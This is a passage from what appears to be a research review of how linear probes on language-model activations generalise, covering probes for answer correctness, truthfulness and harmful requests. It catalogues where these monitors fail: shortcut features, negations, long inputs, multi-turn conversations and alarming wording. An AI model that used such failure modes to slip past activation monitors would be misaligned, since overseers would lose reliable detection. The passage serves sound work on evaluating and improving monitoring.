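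In the paper's main experiment, a linear fit on this similarity explained 98% of the variation in the probes' AUC on new data, where AUC is the probability that a probe scores a positive example above a negative one. It explained 83% when the covariance within classes replaced the total covariance, and 79% for probes based on the difference between class averages. Calculating the similarity requires labelled data from the new distribution to fit the second probe. The result also does not show whether the two probes differ because the first had inaccurate weights or because the relation between activations and label changed.

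*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examined probes that use a language model's activations to predict whether its answer is correct. The probes did worse on new tasks, especially those with long answers, but probes trained on each task separately still worked well. The activations therefore still contained information about correctness, but their relation to correctness appeared to differ between tasks. This is closer to concept shift than to a change in variance.

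Other probes seem to rely on shortcuts. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026), probes that estimated language learners' proficiency lost 37.9% of their performance on new collections of texts, apparently because they relied on language and topic. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that earlier truthfulness probes failed on simple negations and may have detected features that merely correlated with truth in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes on Google's models struggled with long inputs and multi-turn conversations. These papers do not attribute the failures to feature variance, but it could have contributed, since a penalised probe favours whichever predictive feature varies most.

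Probes sometimes keep working under a shift. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four language models and found that they still worked, without retraining, on later models derived from these. The probes also flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests in a set written to sound harmful, so they were partly detecting alarming wording. *Legible Failures* (2026) used probes to detect when a model had incorrectly matched items in its prompt. In all six models tested, the frozen probe remained better than the model's own confidence when the vocabulary, the irrelevant text or the amount of interfering material changed. The linear formula would give this result if the features the probe used varied about as much after each change as before, which researchers with access to the activations could check.
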